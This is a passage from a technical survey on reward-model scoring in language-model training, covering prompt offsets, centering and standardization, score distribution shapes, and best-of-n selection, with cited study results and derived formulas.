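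Landesberg's study also shows how such shares affect a common check on judges, the correlation between their scores and the labels. This correlation was 0.47 over all responses but only 0.27 within prompts. Choosing the response that the judge scored highest out of four captured only 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have made over a random one, partly because the judge used about 20 different scores and so often gave ties. The reported figures imply that about seven eighths of the covariance between scores and labels lay between prompts, and that the prompt averages of scores and labels had a correlation of about 0.53. The judge was therefore better at telling which prompts had received good responses than at telling which response to a prompt was best.

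### Replacing the prompt with a generic instruction

A prompt offset could come from the text of the prompt itself. For example, a reward model might give high scores after short questions. To test this, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept every response but replaced all the prompts with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond." An offset that depended only on the prompt's text would then be the same for every response and add nothing to S. Whatever remained of S would have to come from the responses, which tend to be similar in topic, length and format when they answer the same prompt.

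Most of the variation between prompts seemed to remain with the generic instruction, where the six models had shares of 0.44 to 0.59 on HelpSteer2. Similar shares don't show that the offsets come from the responses, because different prompts may have scored high each time. The correlation between a prompt's mean score with its own text and its mean score with the generic instruction ranged from 0.13 to 0.81 on HelpSteer2, and from 0.01 to 0.54 on HelpSteer. The clearest case is URM-8B, whose share on HelpSteer fell only from 0.58 to 0.54. Its two sets of prompt means had a correlation of 0.01, so one pattern of offsets had replaced another.

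The correlation between a prompt's mean score and its mean human rating on HelpSteer fell from 0.40 to 0.58 with the original prompts to between −0.03 and 0.15 with the generic instruction. The part of the offsets that tracks human ratings therefore seems to depend on how well the responses fit their prompt. However, a detailed answer to "Please respond." is an odd input, and reward models may behave differently on it.

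The researchers also tried the reverse, attaching the same polite but empty reply to every prompt. If the prompt's text alone set the offset, this reply's score would follow the prompt's usual mean score. The correlation between the two ranged from −0.30 to 0.40 across the six models, so the prompt's text explains at most part of the offset in some models.

Responses to one prompt often share a format because the prompt specifies it. In *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Shi and colleagues studied score offsets between formats. They built a dataset of 50,000 prompts and responses in 20 formats, such as advertisements, poems and technical articles, and trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on it. The model's mean scores differed between formats, and technical articles scored much higher than the rest.

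These offsets are harmless as long as all the responses to a prompt have the same format. But the network reads the prompt and response together, so it may attach the offset to the response's format instead of the prompt. A response in the wrong format can then get the offset for that format. In one of the paper's examples, a prompt asks for an advertising phrase about healthy eating, and the reward model scored a technical article higher (−3.01) than an advertisement (−3.15). Reinforcement learning against such a model could teach a policy to write technical articles whatever the user asks for. This example is only an illustration, and in another one, about a night under the stars, the same reward model ranked the technical article last.

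To correct the problem, Wang and colleagues added a second output that predicts the offset C from the network's internal state at the end of the prompt. A new term in the loss penalizes the squared distance between C and each of the pair's two scores. During reinforcement learning, they subtract C from the reward. After training with this term, the reward model ranked the advertisement first. The term's effect on the network's training must have caused that change, because C is the same for every response to a prompt and subtracting it cannot change their ranking. The term is smallest when C is the midpoint of the two scores, where it equals half the squared gap between them, so it also pulls the scores together.

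The correction lowered accuracy on ordinary chat comparisons from 89.7% to 74.0% and raised accuracy on reasoning comparisons from 52.2% to 55.4%. Policies trained with the corrected rewards did better on two of four knowledge and reasoning tests, about the same on a third and slightly worse on the fourth. A version that also corrected for response length kept most of the accuracy on chat.

### Predicting a prompt's mean score before seeing any response

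If each prompt's offset were an independent random number, nobody could predict it for a new prompt. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) largely succeeded in predicting prompts' mean scores. They took 4,000 prompts, split equally between coding, mathematics, instruction following and general chat, sampled 32 responses to each from five language models, and averaged the scores by prompt for each language model. They used a separate, off-the-shelf model to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the text's meaning. They then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of those numbers, to the mean scores on half the prompts and tested it on the other half.

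For the reward model OpenAssistant-RM, the probe explained about half the variance in the mean scores of new prompts (R² of 0.46 to 0.59, depending on which language model wrote the responses). Part of this came from differences between categories, and R² within categories was lower, at 0.39 to 0.49 for general chat and 0.19 to 0.34 for mathematics. For two other reward models, the overall R² was 0.29 to 0.45 and 0.22 to 0.44. In a few categories it was negative, so guessing the average would have worked better.

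Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran a similar probe on HelpSteer2 and found an R² of only 0.07 to 0.31 on new prompts. They had only two responses per prompt, which limits how high R² can be. If S is 0.5, a third of the variance in two-response averages is sampling error, so even a perfect probe could reach only 0.67. With 32 responses per prompt, the limit is 0.97. The same kind of probe reached 0.38 to 0.53 on the prompts used to fit it, which is why the test needs separate prompts.

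Hasanaliyev and colleagues suggest two explanations, which they call speculative, for why an offset can be predictable even though the loss doesn't depend on it. Training data usually contain many prompts with few responses each, so one scale that works for all of them may be the easiest for a network to learn. Some responses, such as refusals, may also score low regardless of the prompt, which would give different prompts a common reference point.

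Being able to predict the offsets doesn't show that they are related to quality. In the earlier example of a random weight on prompt length, a probe given the length could predict the arbitrary offset perfectly. The paper's main application doesn't show a relation to quality either. It uses the predictions to choose which language model should answer each prompt, and this improved the balance between reward and cost. But the choice only compares predicted scores for the same prompt, so the offset cancels.

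### Keeping the best responses across prompts

A stronger test is to remove the prompt means and see whether decisions get better or worse. For each of the six reward models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled the 1,512 HelpSteer responses and kept the 30% with the highest raw scores. The mean helpfulness of the kept responses ranged from 3.20 to 3.33 across the models. Random selection would have given 2.83, and selection by the human ratings themselves would have given 3.73.

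The researchers then centered the scores by subtracting, for each prompt, the mean score of twelve other responses generated by two small language models. This preserved the order of responses within every prompt, but the mean helpfulness of the kept responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which had the largest drop, centering replaced half of the kept responses, shifting the selection from prompts with good responses toward prompts with poor ones. The removed responses had an average rating of 3.31 and their replacements averaged 2.65, so replacing half of the set lowered the mean by 0.33.

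They found similar losses when a program checked whether responses obeyed explicit instructions. When the measure was the number of key facts in a news summary, five of the six models showed similar losses. The two Claude judges lost 0.10 and 0.22 points of helpfulness. Selecting by prompt-level information alone, which assigns the same value to every response to a prompt, gave an average helpfulness of 3.02 to 3.15, well above random selection.

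Under simple assumptions, one can derive when centering should help. Suppose that a response's true quality has a between-prompt share s, and that its score equals its quality plus one error shared by the whole prompt and another specific to the response. Let all the parts be independent and normally distributed. The average quality of the top-scoring fraction then exceeds the pool's average in proportion to the covariance between score and quality, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Centering multiplies the covariance by 1 − s, since it discards real differences between prompts. Subtracting the mean of m reference responses from the same policy multiplies the variance of the scores by (1 − S)(1 + 1/m). The fraction of the gain over random selection that remains is therefore

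(1 − s) / √((1 − S)(1 + 1/m)).

With S = 0.5 and many references, centering raises the gain by 41% if all prompts have equally good responses (s = 0), because it removes only error. If s is also 0.5, centering lowers the gain by 29%. The share S is the same in both cases, so whether centering helps depends on s, which has to come from human ratings or another measure of quality.

The HelpSteer results allow a rough check of the formula. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also centered each response on the other three rated responses to its prompt, so m = 3. Their averages imply that the six models kept 55% to 66% of their gain. With the observed human share of 0.26, the formula predicts 86% to 108%. With 0.55, the highest of the values corrected for annotator noise, it predicts 53% to 66%. The second range is encouragingly close to the result, but the agreement depends on choosing that correction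 after seeing the result.

In HelpSteer2, by contrast, prompts hardly differ in average human rating. Subtracting the score of the only other response to the same prompt changed the rank correlation with human ratings by between −0.07 and +0.03. The formula also predicts small changes in both directions for s = 0 and m = 1, because one response is a noisy estimate of the prompt's mean. The average rating of the top 30% still fell slightly or moderately for every model, so centering on one response did not improve the selection even in this favorable setting.

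### Training on the correct prompt means

The centering experiments change the scores of finished models. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also changed the training, by splitting the squared-error loss into one part for differences within a prompt and another for the prompt's mean. They trained models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four rated responses each. One version learned from the correct mean ratings, and another had no target for the mean. A third learned from mean ratings shuffled among the prompts, to check whether any benefit came from matching each mean to its own prompt. They trained each version with five random seeds and tested it on 1,123 new prompts.

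| Training target for the prompt mean (1.7 billion parameters) | Helpfulness of the top 30% | Pairwise accuracy within prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct mean | 3.345 | 75.3% |
| Shuffled means | 3.234 | 74.7% |
| None | 3.226 | 76.1% |

Correct per-prompt means improved the selection by about 0.11 points over either alternative, and did so with every seed. The smaller models showed the same pattern. At both sizes, the version without a mean target ranked responses to the same prompt best, so a benchmark that only compares such responses would have given a higher score to a model that was worse at filtering data.

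A second experiment used HelpSteer2 pairs and included ordinary Bradley-Terry training. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model with correct means selected responses rated 0.18 points higher than those the Bradley-Terry model selected. Correct means can help even though the human share is near zero in this dataset, because the average rating still varies between pairs. Some pairs happen to contain two good responses and others two bad ones, and the correct mean lets the model distinguish them.

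### An undetermined offset can still carry information

These findings are compatible with the proof that the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't depend on prompt-dependent offsets. The proof doesn't show that a trained network's offsets are arbitrary, and an offset can reflect real quality, as in the earlier example of correct steps.

The evidence suggests that only part of the variation between prompts is meaningful. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split each prompt's HelpSteer responses in half and found a correlation of 0.22 to 0.31 between the mean score of one half and the mean human rating of the other. Because the halves contain different responses, this correlation shows that the scores reflect something common to the prompt's responses, not only the quality of the particular ones scored. The mean human ratings of the two halves had a correlation of only 0.38, so by the usual correction for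 noise, even a perfect measure of the prompt's level would reach about 0.62. The models therefore captured a real but limited part of that level.

Other parts of the offsets look unrelated to quality. On single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts, all seventeen scorers tested rated responses to the longer half of the prompts lower on average, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings of responses to the two halves differed by only 0.05 standard deviations, which could be chance. Ten of the scorers differed from the human ratings by more than chance would explain.

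The researchers tried to keep the informative part of the variation between prompts and discard the rest. Using half the prompts, they fitted separate weights to the prompt's reference mean and to the response's distance from it. On the other half, this changed the helpfulness of the kept responses by −0.011 to +0.018 points compared with raw scores, which is no clear improvement. More ratings or a better estimate of the prompt's level might help more.

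### Dependence on the reference policy and the downstream test

The loss from centering depends heavily on where the reference responses come from. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B kept about 66% of its gain over random selection with the other rated responses as references, but only about 25% with the twelve generated ones. DPA-Mistral-7B kept more with the generated responses, nearly 90% compared with 55%. The generated responses were two to three times as long as the rated ones, and reward models may react differently to length. Adding references from a third language model changed the loss only slightly. None of these reference sets isolates the effect of the prompt, because each set's mean score also reflects how well its policy answers that prompt.

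A fixed cutoff on raw scores can admit far more responses than intended on a new dataset, even if the scores are informative within the old one. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a score threshold that kept 30% of responses on half of the HelpSteer prompts. The same threshold kept 26% to 35% on the other half, but on HelpSteer2 it kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models.

It is also unclear whether better selection leads to better language models. In a preliminary test, the researchers filtered a training set by raw scores and by centered scores, then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each filtered set. The two sets shared only 30% of their combined contents, yet neither of two language-model judges preferred one trained model over the other. Neither model clearly beat the one that training started from, so training had little effect that the choice of filter could change. The judges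 were also unreliable. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, one judge gave a consistent verdict on only 22% to 27% of the prompts and the other on 8% to 12%.

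## Score distributions within one prompt and in the pool

The shape of a pooled histogram depends on the between-prompt share S, the shape of each prompt's own distribution, and how much the prompt scales differ. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 show a total of 26 plots of single-prompt distributions, though eleven of these are for partly written responses rather than whole prompts.

Skewness and excess kurtosis help describe the shapes of the distributions. Skewness is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. It is zero for a symmetric distribution and negative when the longer tail is on the low side. Excess kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviation, divided by the fourth power of the standard deviation, minus 3. It is zero for a normal distribution and positive when extreme scores are more common than in a normal distribution.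 With n normally distributed scores, the standard errors of skewness and excess kurtosis are about √(6/n) and √(24/n), which gives 0.43 and 0.87 for 32 responses, and 0.03 and 0.05 for 8,192.

### Two peaks on grade-school math problems

The most striking departure from a normal shape comes from Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*. They sampled 1,024 responses to each of nine randomly chosen grade-school math problems from GSM8K and scored them with Tülu-3-8B-RM. They fitted a mixture of two normal distributions to each problem's histogram and found two peaks with different means and spreads. They report the same pattern for all three reward models they used. The fit doesn't test for two peaks, because such a mixture also fits a single skewed peak fairly well.

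Faria and Smith suspect that Bradley-Terry training causes the peaks by pushing preferred and rejected responses into separate clusters. But the same response can win one comparison and lose the next, so it doesn't belong to either cluster permanently. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, provide a way to check the idea. They worked out which scores minimize the Bradley-Terry loss when each chosen response is the best of N samples and each rejected response is the worst of N other samples. Let u be the fraction of the model's responses to the prompt that are worse than a given response. If responses rarely repeat, their formula becomes

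r = (N − 1) log(u / (1 − u)) + c(x),

where c(x) is the free prompt offset. For ordinary samples u is uniform, as in the KL calculation for best-of-n, so the scores have a logistic distribution, which is symmetric with a single peak and an excess kurtosis of 1.2. This holds whatever the distribution of true quality.

The training responses form two clusters when N is large. With N = 8, the chosen scores peak 14.6 points above the center and the rejected scores peak 14.6 points below it. But Faria and Smith plotted ordinary samples, and a model that perfectly fit even this sharply contrasting data would give ordinary samples a single peak. The calculation shows that the loss alone doesn't produce two peaks in ordinary samples, but it doesn't rule out their explanation, because a real network fits its data imperfectly.

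More likely, the peaks correspond to right and wrong answers. Faria and Smith's accuracy figures show that many problems had both. The most common answer among the 1,024 responses was right for 86.3% of GSM8K problems, but the highest-scoring response was right for only 74.3%. So on at least 12% of the problems, the most common answer was right but a wrong answer scored highest. The upper peak on those problems must therefore include at least one wrong answer.

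The gap between the scores of right and wrong answers depends on the reward. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) uses an unusual reward, a log-probability from a second language model. Among prompts with both right and wrong responses, the right ones had the higher average reward in 71% to 90%, depending on the domain. On GSM8K, a random right response had a higher reward than a random wrong one with a probability of 83%. If both groups have normal scores with equal standard deviations, their averages are then 1.35 standard deviations apart. Two such groups of equal size produce two peaks only when their averages are more than 2 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to a probability of 92%. With a reward of this quality, a mixture of right and wrong answers would therefore have one broad peak.

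Training and correctness could also both contribute. If 99% of annotators prefer a right answer to a wrong one, the best-fitting score gap is 4.6 points (the log-odds of their choice), while the best-fitting gap between two right answers that split opinion evenly is zero. The language model would then have created the two groups, right and wrong answers, and Bradley-Terry training would set the distance between their scores.

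Faria and Smith trained one of their reward models on pairs selected using the correct answers. For that model, "preferred" and "right" mean the same thing, so its histograms can't be used to separate the explanations. GSM8K comes with an answer key, so an easy and better check is to plot the scores of right and wrong answers to each problem separately. If each plot has one peak, correctness explains the pattern. If the right answers alone have two peaks, something other than correctness is involved, such as two styles of solution.

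Faria and Smith attribute the normal shape of each peak to the central limit theorem, reasoning that a network's output is a sum of billions of random variables. This argument is weak because the weights are fixed after training and only the response varies, so a single feature of the response, such as a wrong final answer, can shift many of the terms at once.

### Low outliers and normal-looking upper tails

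In *BEACON*, Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025) present a method for deciding during best-of-n sampling whether another response is worth generating. The method assumes that each prompt's scores are normally distributed. The researchers checked this by eye, using histograms of scores for two prompts from a 70-billion-parameter reward model in Nvidia's Nemotron series. One histogram looks roughly normal, and the other has mostly high scores with a few much lower ones. Their ordinary best-of-n runs drew 32 responses per prompt. Samples of that size often have a skewness of 0.4 by chance, so a normal-looking histogram would be weak evidence that the scores are normally distributed.

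The low outliers could have the same cause as the two peaks. Suppose most responses to a prompt are good and the rest are bad. Both groups have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, but the bad ones average 3 points lower. The shape of the score distribution then depends on the share of bad responses.

| Share of bad responses | Skewness | Excess kurtosis | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
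| 5% | −0.68 | 1.35 | One peak with a long lower tail |
| 20% | −0.68 | 0.09 | One peak with a shoulder on the low side |
| 50% | 0 | −0.96 | Two equal peaks |

An easy question and a hard one could therefore have very different histograms even if the reward model scores right answers the same way on both questions, and wrong answers the same way on both. In the 5% case, the upper tail comes almost entirely from the good responses and is normal, although the whole distribution is not.

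Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, found normal-looking upper tails of this kind. They had a small Llama model complete partial responses to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, many times each, and scored the completions with Skywork-Reward-V2. For two partial responses, they collected 5,000 scores each and drew Q-Q plots, which set the sorted scores against the values expected from a normal distribution. If the scores are normal, the points lie on a straight line. The paper measures straightness by R², which is 1 for a perfect line.

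| Partial response | R², all scores against a normal distribution | R², top 20% against the upper tail of a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 0.985 | 0.996 |
| Example 2 | 0.971 | 0.999 |

These R² values are weaker evidence of normality than they look, because a Q-Q plot sorts both sets of numbers and so always comes out fairly straight. If R² is the squared correlation of the plotted points, even a uniform distribution would reach 3/π, or 0.955, against a normal one. The results for the top 20% are stronger evidence. Comparing an exponential tail with the top fifth of a normal distribution gives an R² of about 0.98, and both measured values are higher. The data therefore favor a normal upper tail over an exponential one, at least down to responses as rare as one in a few thousand.

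Li and colleagues plotted the scores for nine more partial responses. The lower 80% of the scores were often skewed or had several peaks, but a normal curve fitted to the top 20% matched the histogram well by eye.

The score distribution for a whole prompt is a mixture of the distributions for many partial responses, so it can differ from theirs. In one theoretical example, Li and colleagues assume that the mean scores of the partial responses are normally distributed with variance σ₀², and that the scores of each partial response's completions are normally distributed around its mean with variance σ₁², which is the same for every partial response. The scores for the whole prompt are then normal with variance σ₀² + σ₁². If the variance of the completions' scores differs between partial responses, the prompt's distribution has longer tails, for the same reason that pools of prompts do.

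The most precise data on score distributions within single prompts come from Aouad and colleagues, whose theory of overoptimization assumes that gold rewards are normally distributed. They checked this assumption on four test prompts, which they chose without looking at the rewards: a scripting question about scrolling, a question about an agent that uses modal logic, a request for motivational story topics, and a question about exams for railway recruitment. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters wrote 8,192 responses to each prompt, and the 70-billion-parameter gold model scored them. Histograms and Q-Q plots showed departures from a normal distribution. Skewness ranged from −0.75 to −0.22, and even −0.22 is about eight standard errors from zero.

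The prompt about story topics had the strongest skewness, −0.75, with an excess kurtosis of 1.19. These values are close to those for 5% bad responses in the table above. A few refusals, cut-off answers or misread requests could produce a low tail like this on a prompt that has no right answer. But many other distributions have the same two values, so someone would have to read the lowest-scoring responses to check whether this is the cause.

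None of these four studies reports a heavy upper tail in the scores within a prompt. However, all four used strong reward models to score ordinary samples, and the scores may be distributed differently for responses from a policy optimized against a reward model.

### How prompt offsets hide the shape within prompts

The effect of pooling follows from a short calculation. Use the earlier split of each score, r = μ + a + e, into the overall mean, the prompt's deviation and the response's deviation. Assume that a is normal and that e has the same distribution for every prompt. When independent quantities are added, their third central moments add up. The third central moment is the average cubed deviation, and it is zero for the normal part a. The pool therefore has the same third central moment as a single prompt but a larger standard deviation. Since the variance within prompts is a fraction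 1 − S of the total,

pooled skewness = within-prompt skewness × (1 − S)^1.5.

Fourth central moments don't simply add, but they do after subtracting three times the squared variance, and this corrected moment is also zero for a normal distribution. Dividing by the squared total variance gives

pooled excess kurtosis = within-prompt excess kurtosis × (1 − S)².

At S = 0.5, 35% of the skewness and 25% of the excess kurtosis remain. The table assumes that every prompt's scores have the distribution shape that Aouad and colleagues found for the story topics. Its last three rows span the shares that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured for other reward models.

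| Between-prompt share S | Pooled skewness | Pooled excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (single prompt) | −0.75 | 1.19 |
| 0.34 | −0.40 | 0.52 |
| 0.50 | −0.27 | 0.30 |
| 0.65 | −0.16 | 0.15 |

Pooled scores could look normally distributed even though every prompt in the pool has two clear peaks. For example, suppose each prompt has equally many good and bad responses, again with a standard deviation of 1 in each group and averages 3 points apart. Adding normally distributed offsets widens both groups in the pool without moving their averages further apart. Once each group has a standard deviation of 1.5, the averages are only 2 standard deviations apart and the peaks merge. This happens at S = 0.28, which is below every share in the table except the first.

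Wan and colleagues pooled scores from many prompts and plotted right and wrong answers separately. Both groups were roughly normal, with different means. This is consistent with right and wrong answers forming two groups within a prompt, but can't confirm it, because prompt offsets may have smoothed both histograms. The difference in means may also come partly from the prompts, because easy questions contribute more right answers and could have higher offsets.

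Offsets that aren't normally distributed can add skewness and excess kurtosis to the pool. The pooled skewness increases by S^1.5 times the skewness of the prompt means, and the pooled excess kurtosis by S² times their excess kurtosis, with negative values lowering the total. In the example of nine responses each to prompts A and B, with an offset of 6 points, S is 0.87. Each prompt's scores have an excess kurtosis of −0.75, and the two prompt means have an excess kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible value. The pool's excess kurtosis is −1.53, almost all of it from the means.

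A 2024 paper introducing a reward model benchmark plotted the scores that several models assigned across all the benchmark's prompts. Few of the distributions looked normal, fewer were centered on zero, and none was both. The paper suggested that future work should identify the best output distribution for reinforcement learning. But prompt offsets determine the center and part of the shape of these pooled distributions, and group-based training subtracts those offsets anyway. The benchmark had only one chosen and one rejected response per prompt, so its scores could not have revealed the shape of the distribution within a prompt.

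The benchmark's successor, *RewardBench 2* (2025), includes a test of score gaps within prompts that have several correct answers. A reward model does well on this test if every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one, and if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change whether the model meets either condition.

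### How unequal prompt scales lengthen the tails

Now suppose that every prompt's scores are normal but that the prompt scale s varies. After subtracting the prompt means, each score is e = s·z, where z is a standard normal variable independent of s. The average of z² is 1 and the average of z⁴ is 3. Writing E for the average over prompts, the pool has variance E s² and an average fourth power of 3E s⁴, so

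excess kurtosis = 3E s⁴ / (E s²)² − 3 = 3 Var(s²) / (E s²)².

This excess kurtosis is positive whenever the scales differ. If half the prompts have s = 1 and half have s = 3, s² is 1 or 9, with a mean of 5 and a variance of 16. The excess kurtosis is 3 × 16/25 = 1.92, even though the scores within each prompt are exactly normal.

The pool in this example has a standard deviation of √5, or 2.24. Scores more than four standard deviations above the mean are about 23 times as common as in a normal distribution, and nearly all of them come from prompts with s = 3. Someone who collected the most extreme scores to study unusual responses would mostly get responses to prompts with a large scale.

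Normally distributed offsets partly hide this effect too. If they are independent of the scales, they multiply the excess kurtosis by (1 − S)², which reduces it from 1.92 to 0.48 at S = 0.5.

If the offsets and scales are related, a pool of symmetric distributions can be skewed. Suppose half the prompts have a mean of 1 and a scale of 1, and half have a mean of −1 and a scale of 2. The third central moment of the pool is three times the covariance between the prompt means and the squared scales, or 3 × (−1.5) = −4.5. The variance is 3.5, so the skewness is −0.69, which is close to that of a single prompt with 5% bad responses. Subtracting each prompt's mean removes the skewness of this pool, but would not remove skewness caused by bad responses.

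### When normal prompts make a heavy-tailed pool

A large excess kurtosis doesn't make a distribution heavy-tailed. Whether a pool of normal prompts has heavy tails depends on the largest scales. If no prompt has a scale above some limit s_max, then for any positive threshold t

P(e > t) ≤ P(z > t / s_max).

The right-hand side is the tail of a normal distribution, which falls faster than any exponential. So if scores within each prompt are normally distributed and the scales are bounded, the pooled scores can't have heavy tails, even with normally distributed offsets. In the example with scales of 1 and 3, the far tail falls like that of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3.

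Unbounded scales can behave differently. A common statistical model for unknown variances is the inverse-gamma distribution. In one standard form, s² = ν/C, where C has a chi-squared distribution with ν degrees of freedom (the sum of ν squared standard normal variables). A centered score is then

e = s·z = z / √(C/ν),

which is the definition of a Student t variable with ν degrees of freedom. For large thresholds t, its tail probability falls like t^(−ν). With ν = 5, doubling a high threshold makes it only about 32 times harder to exceed, whereas an exponential tail would eventually fall by any factor one cares to name. The pool is heavy-tailed, yet the scores for every single prompt are normal.

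For ν above 4, the excess kurtosis of this pool is 6/(ν − 4), which agrees with the formula for unequal scales. When ν = 5, the excess kurtosis is 6, and about one score in 1,500 lies more than five standard deviations above the mean, compared with one in 3.5 million for a normal distribution.

Wan and colleagues derive a Student t distribution by the same mathematics, but theirs describes uncertainty about a single prompt. Their method predicts the prompt's next score when its mean and variance are unknown, using an inverse-gamma distribution for the uncertainty about the variance. With their settings, the prediction has 2 degrees of freedom after three responses and 31 after 32, so it approaches a normal distribution as more responses are sampled. The t distribution of a pool comes from real differences between prompts, so sampling more responses doesn't remove it.

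A dataset has a finite number of prompts and therefore a largest scale, so calling its pool heavy-tailed is really a prediction about prompts that nobody has sampled yet. Errors in the estimated scales also make them look more unequal than they are. Let V be the relative variance of the squared scales, Var(s²)/(E s²)². If the scores are normal and each variance comes from k responses, using the usual divisor k − 1, the estimates have an average relative variance of about

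V_observed = (1 + V)(k + 1)/(k − 1) − 1.

Even if all prompts had the same scale, V_observed would be 0.67 with four responses per prompt and 0.06 with 32. Solving the formula for V removes this part of the error but doesn't help much with the tail, which depends on a few prompts with very large scales.

Some models of overoptimization predict that gold reward collapses when a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. These predictions concern the responses a policy chooses among for a given prompt, but heavy tails in scores pooled across prompts could come entirely from differences between prompts. Testing whether the errors are heavy-tailed requires gold rewards as well as proxy scores.

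### Reading the plots in order

Someone with a new set of scores can separate these influences with three kinds of plot in addition to the raw histogram. The table below shows why all three are useful, using the excess kurtosis of four artificial pools, each with S = 0.5 and many responses per prompt. The prompt means are normally distributed except in the last row.

| What the pool contains | Single prompts | Raw pool | Centered scores | Standardized scores |
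|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal prompts with equal scales | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-tailed prompts with equal scales | 1.92 | 0.48 | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| Normal prompts, half with s = 1 and half with s = 3 | 0 | 0.48 | 1.92 | 0 |
| Normal prompts with equal scales and two equally common means | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |

A good first step is to plot a histogram of scores for each of a dozen or so prompts, chosen at random without looking at their scores, using about 1,000 responses per prompt sampled from the language model of interest. With 1,000 responses, the standard errors are about 0.08 for skewness and 0.15 for excess kurtosis. The histograms can reveal several peaks, a long lower tail, or many responses tied at the same score. Coloring the responses by correctness, length or format often helps to explain a peak, as does reading a few responses from each part of the histogram. A Q-Q plot shows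 the tails more clearly. A sample of 1,000 responses can't show how high the best of 60,000 would score, so a best-of-n calculation that goes that far has to assume a shape for the tail.

The next step is to subtract each prompt's mean and pool the centered scores from as many prompts as possible. Any feature of the raw histogram that disappears at this step came from the prompt means, or from a relationship between the means and the scales. The pooled histogram still combines the shapes of the distributions within prompts with differences in scale between prompts. If most of the extreme 1% of centered scores come from a few prompts, unequal scales are the likely cause.

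Dividing each prompt's centered scores by that prompt's standard deviation and pooling them again removes the differences in scale and leaves an average of the single-prompt shapes. If all the prompts share one shape with excess kurtosis κ, the pooled centered scores have excess kurtosis κ(1 + V) + 3V before the division, so comparing the two plots gives an estimate of V. In the third row of the table, excess kurtosis drops from 1.92 to 0, which implies V = 0.64, the true value (16/25).

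Pooling standardized scores still averages their distributions over prompts. Opposite skews can cancel out, and two peaks can blur together if their positions differ between prompts. The pooled scores can therefore look normal even when the scores for single prompts don't, so it is still necessary to look at single prompts.

Both adjustments also distort the shape of the score distribution when there are few responses per prompt. Centering on the mean of the same k responses multiplies the skewness by (k − 2)/√(k(k − 1)). With two responses per prompt, the skewness is always zero because the two centered scores are equal in size and opposite in sign. With four responses, 58% of the skewness remains, and with 32 responses, 95% does.

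Standardizing normal scores by the mean and standard deviation of the same k responses gives them an excess kurtosis of −6/(k + 1) instead of zero. This assumes the standard deviation uses the divisor k, as in the GRPO example. With four responses per prompt, the standardized scores are spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73, so their histogram is flat even though the raw scores within each prompt are normal. With 32 responses, the excess kurtosis is −0.18 and the histogram is close to normal.

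## Standardizing scores for best-of-n

Per-prompt standardization cannot change which response best-of-n selects. It can change the reported benefit of selection, because an average over prompts depends on the unit used for each prompt's gain. It also affects any rule that applies the same criterion to many prompts, such as stopping sampling once a response scores high enough.

### Why the selected response stays the same

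Best-of-n depends only on the order of a prompt's scores, so applying a strictly increasing function to them doesn't change which response is chosen, even if the function differs between prompts. Per-prompt standardization replaces each score r with (r − m)/s, where m is the mean of the prompt's scores and s is their standard deviation. This function is strictly increasing because s is positive. Even bad estimates of m and s don't change the choice, as long as the same estimates are used for all n responses.

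Ties are an exception, because a large prompt offset can erase small differences between responses when scores are stored with a fixed number of significant digits. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) used scores stored in bfloat16, a compact format of this kind. Possible scores in bfloat16 are 0.008 apart between 1 and 2, but 0.0625 apart between 8 and 16. Only 6% to 40% of the 960 scores for a typical prompt were distinct, depending on the models and dataset. Ties had a tiny effect on selection in these data, lowering the average rank of the selected response by at most about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 for n of 80 or more.

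Standardization can also change which response is chosen when a developer adds up the scores of several reward models. An offset in one model's scores still doesn't affect the choice, because it shifts the sum equally for every response to the prompt. But dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation changes how much weight each model has, and a nonlinear transform changes how much a strength on one measure can make up for a weakness on another.

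*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) replaces each score r with log σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is a reference score for the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that people prefer the response to the reference. If judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent, the sum of the two transformed scores is the log-probability that the response beats both references.

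In an example from the paper, one response has a 90% probability of beating the reference on each measure, and another has probabilities of 45% and 99%. The raw score differences add up to 4.39 for both responses, so a raw sum ranks them equally. The probability of beating both references is 81% for the first response and 45% for the second, so the transformed sum selects the first. In best-of-n experiments with n up to 191, responses selected by the transformed sum beat the median response on both measures more often than those selected by the best weighted sum of raw scores. A larger reward model that was not used for selection judged the results.

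### Three units for the gain

The gain from best-of-n is the average score of the selected response minus the average score of a random response to the same prompt. The prompt offset cancels in this difference, but the prompt scale does not. If a prompt's scores are normal with standard deviation s, the gain is e_n·s, where e_n is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of e_n is 1.03 for n = 4, 1.77 for n = 16, 2.34 for n = 64 and 3.24 for n = 1,000.

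To report one number for many prompts, someone has to choose a unit. Writing E for the average over prompts, the pooled scores have a variance of E s²/(1 − S), because the variance within prompts is a fraction 1 − S of the total. The average gain is therefore

raw: e_n · E s

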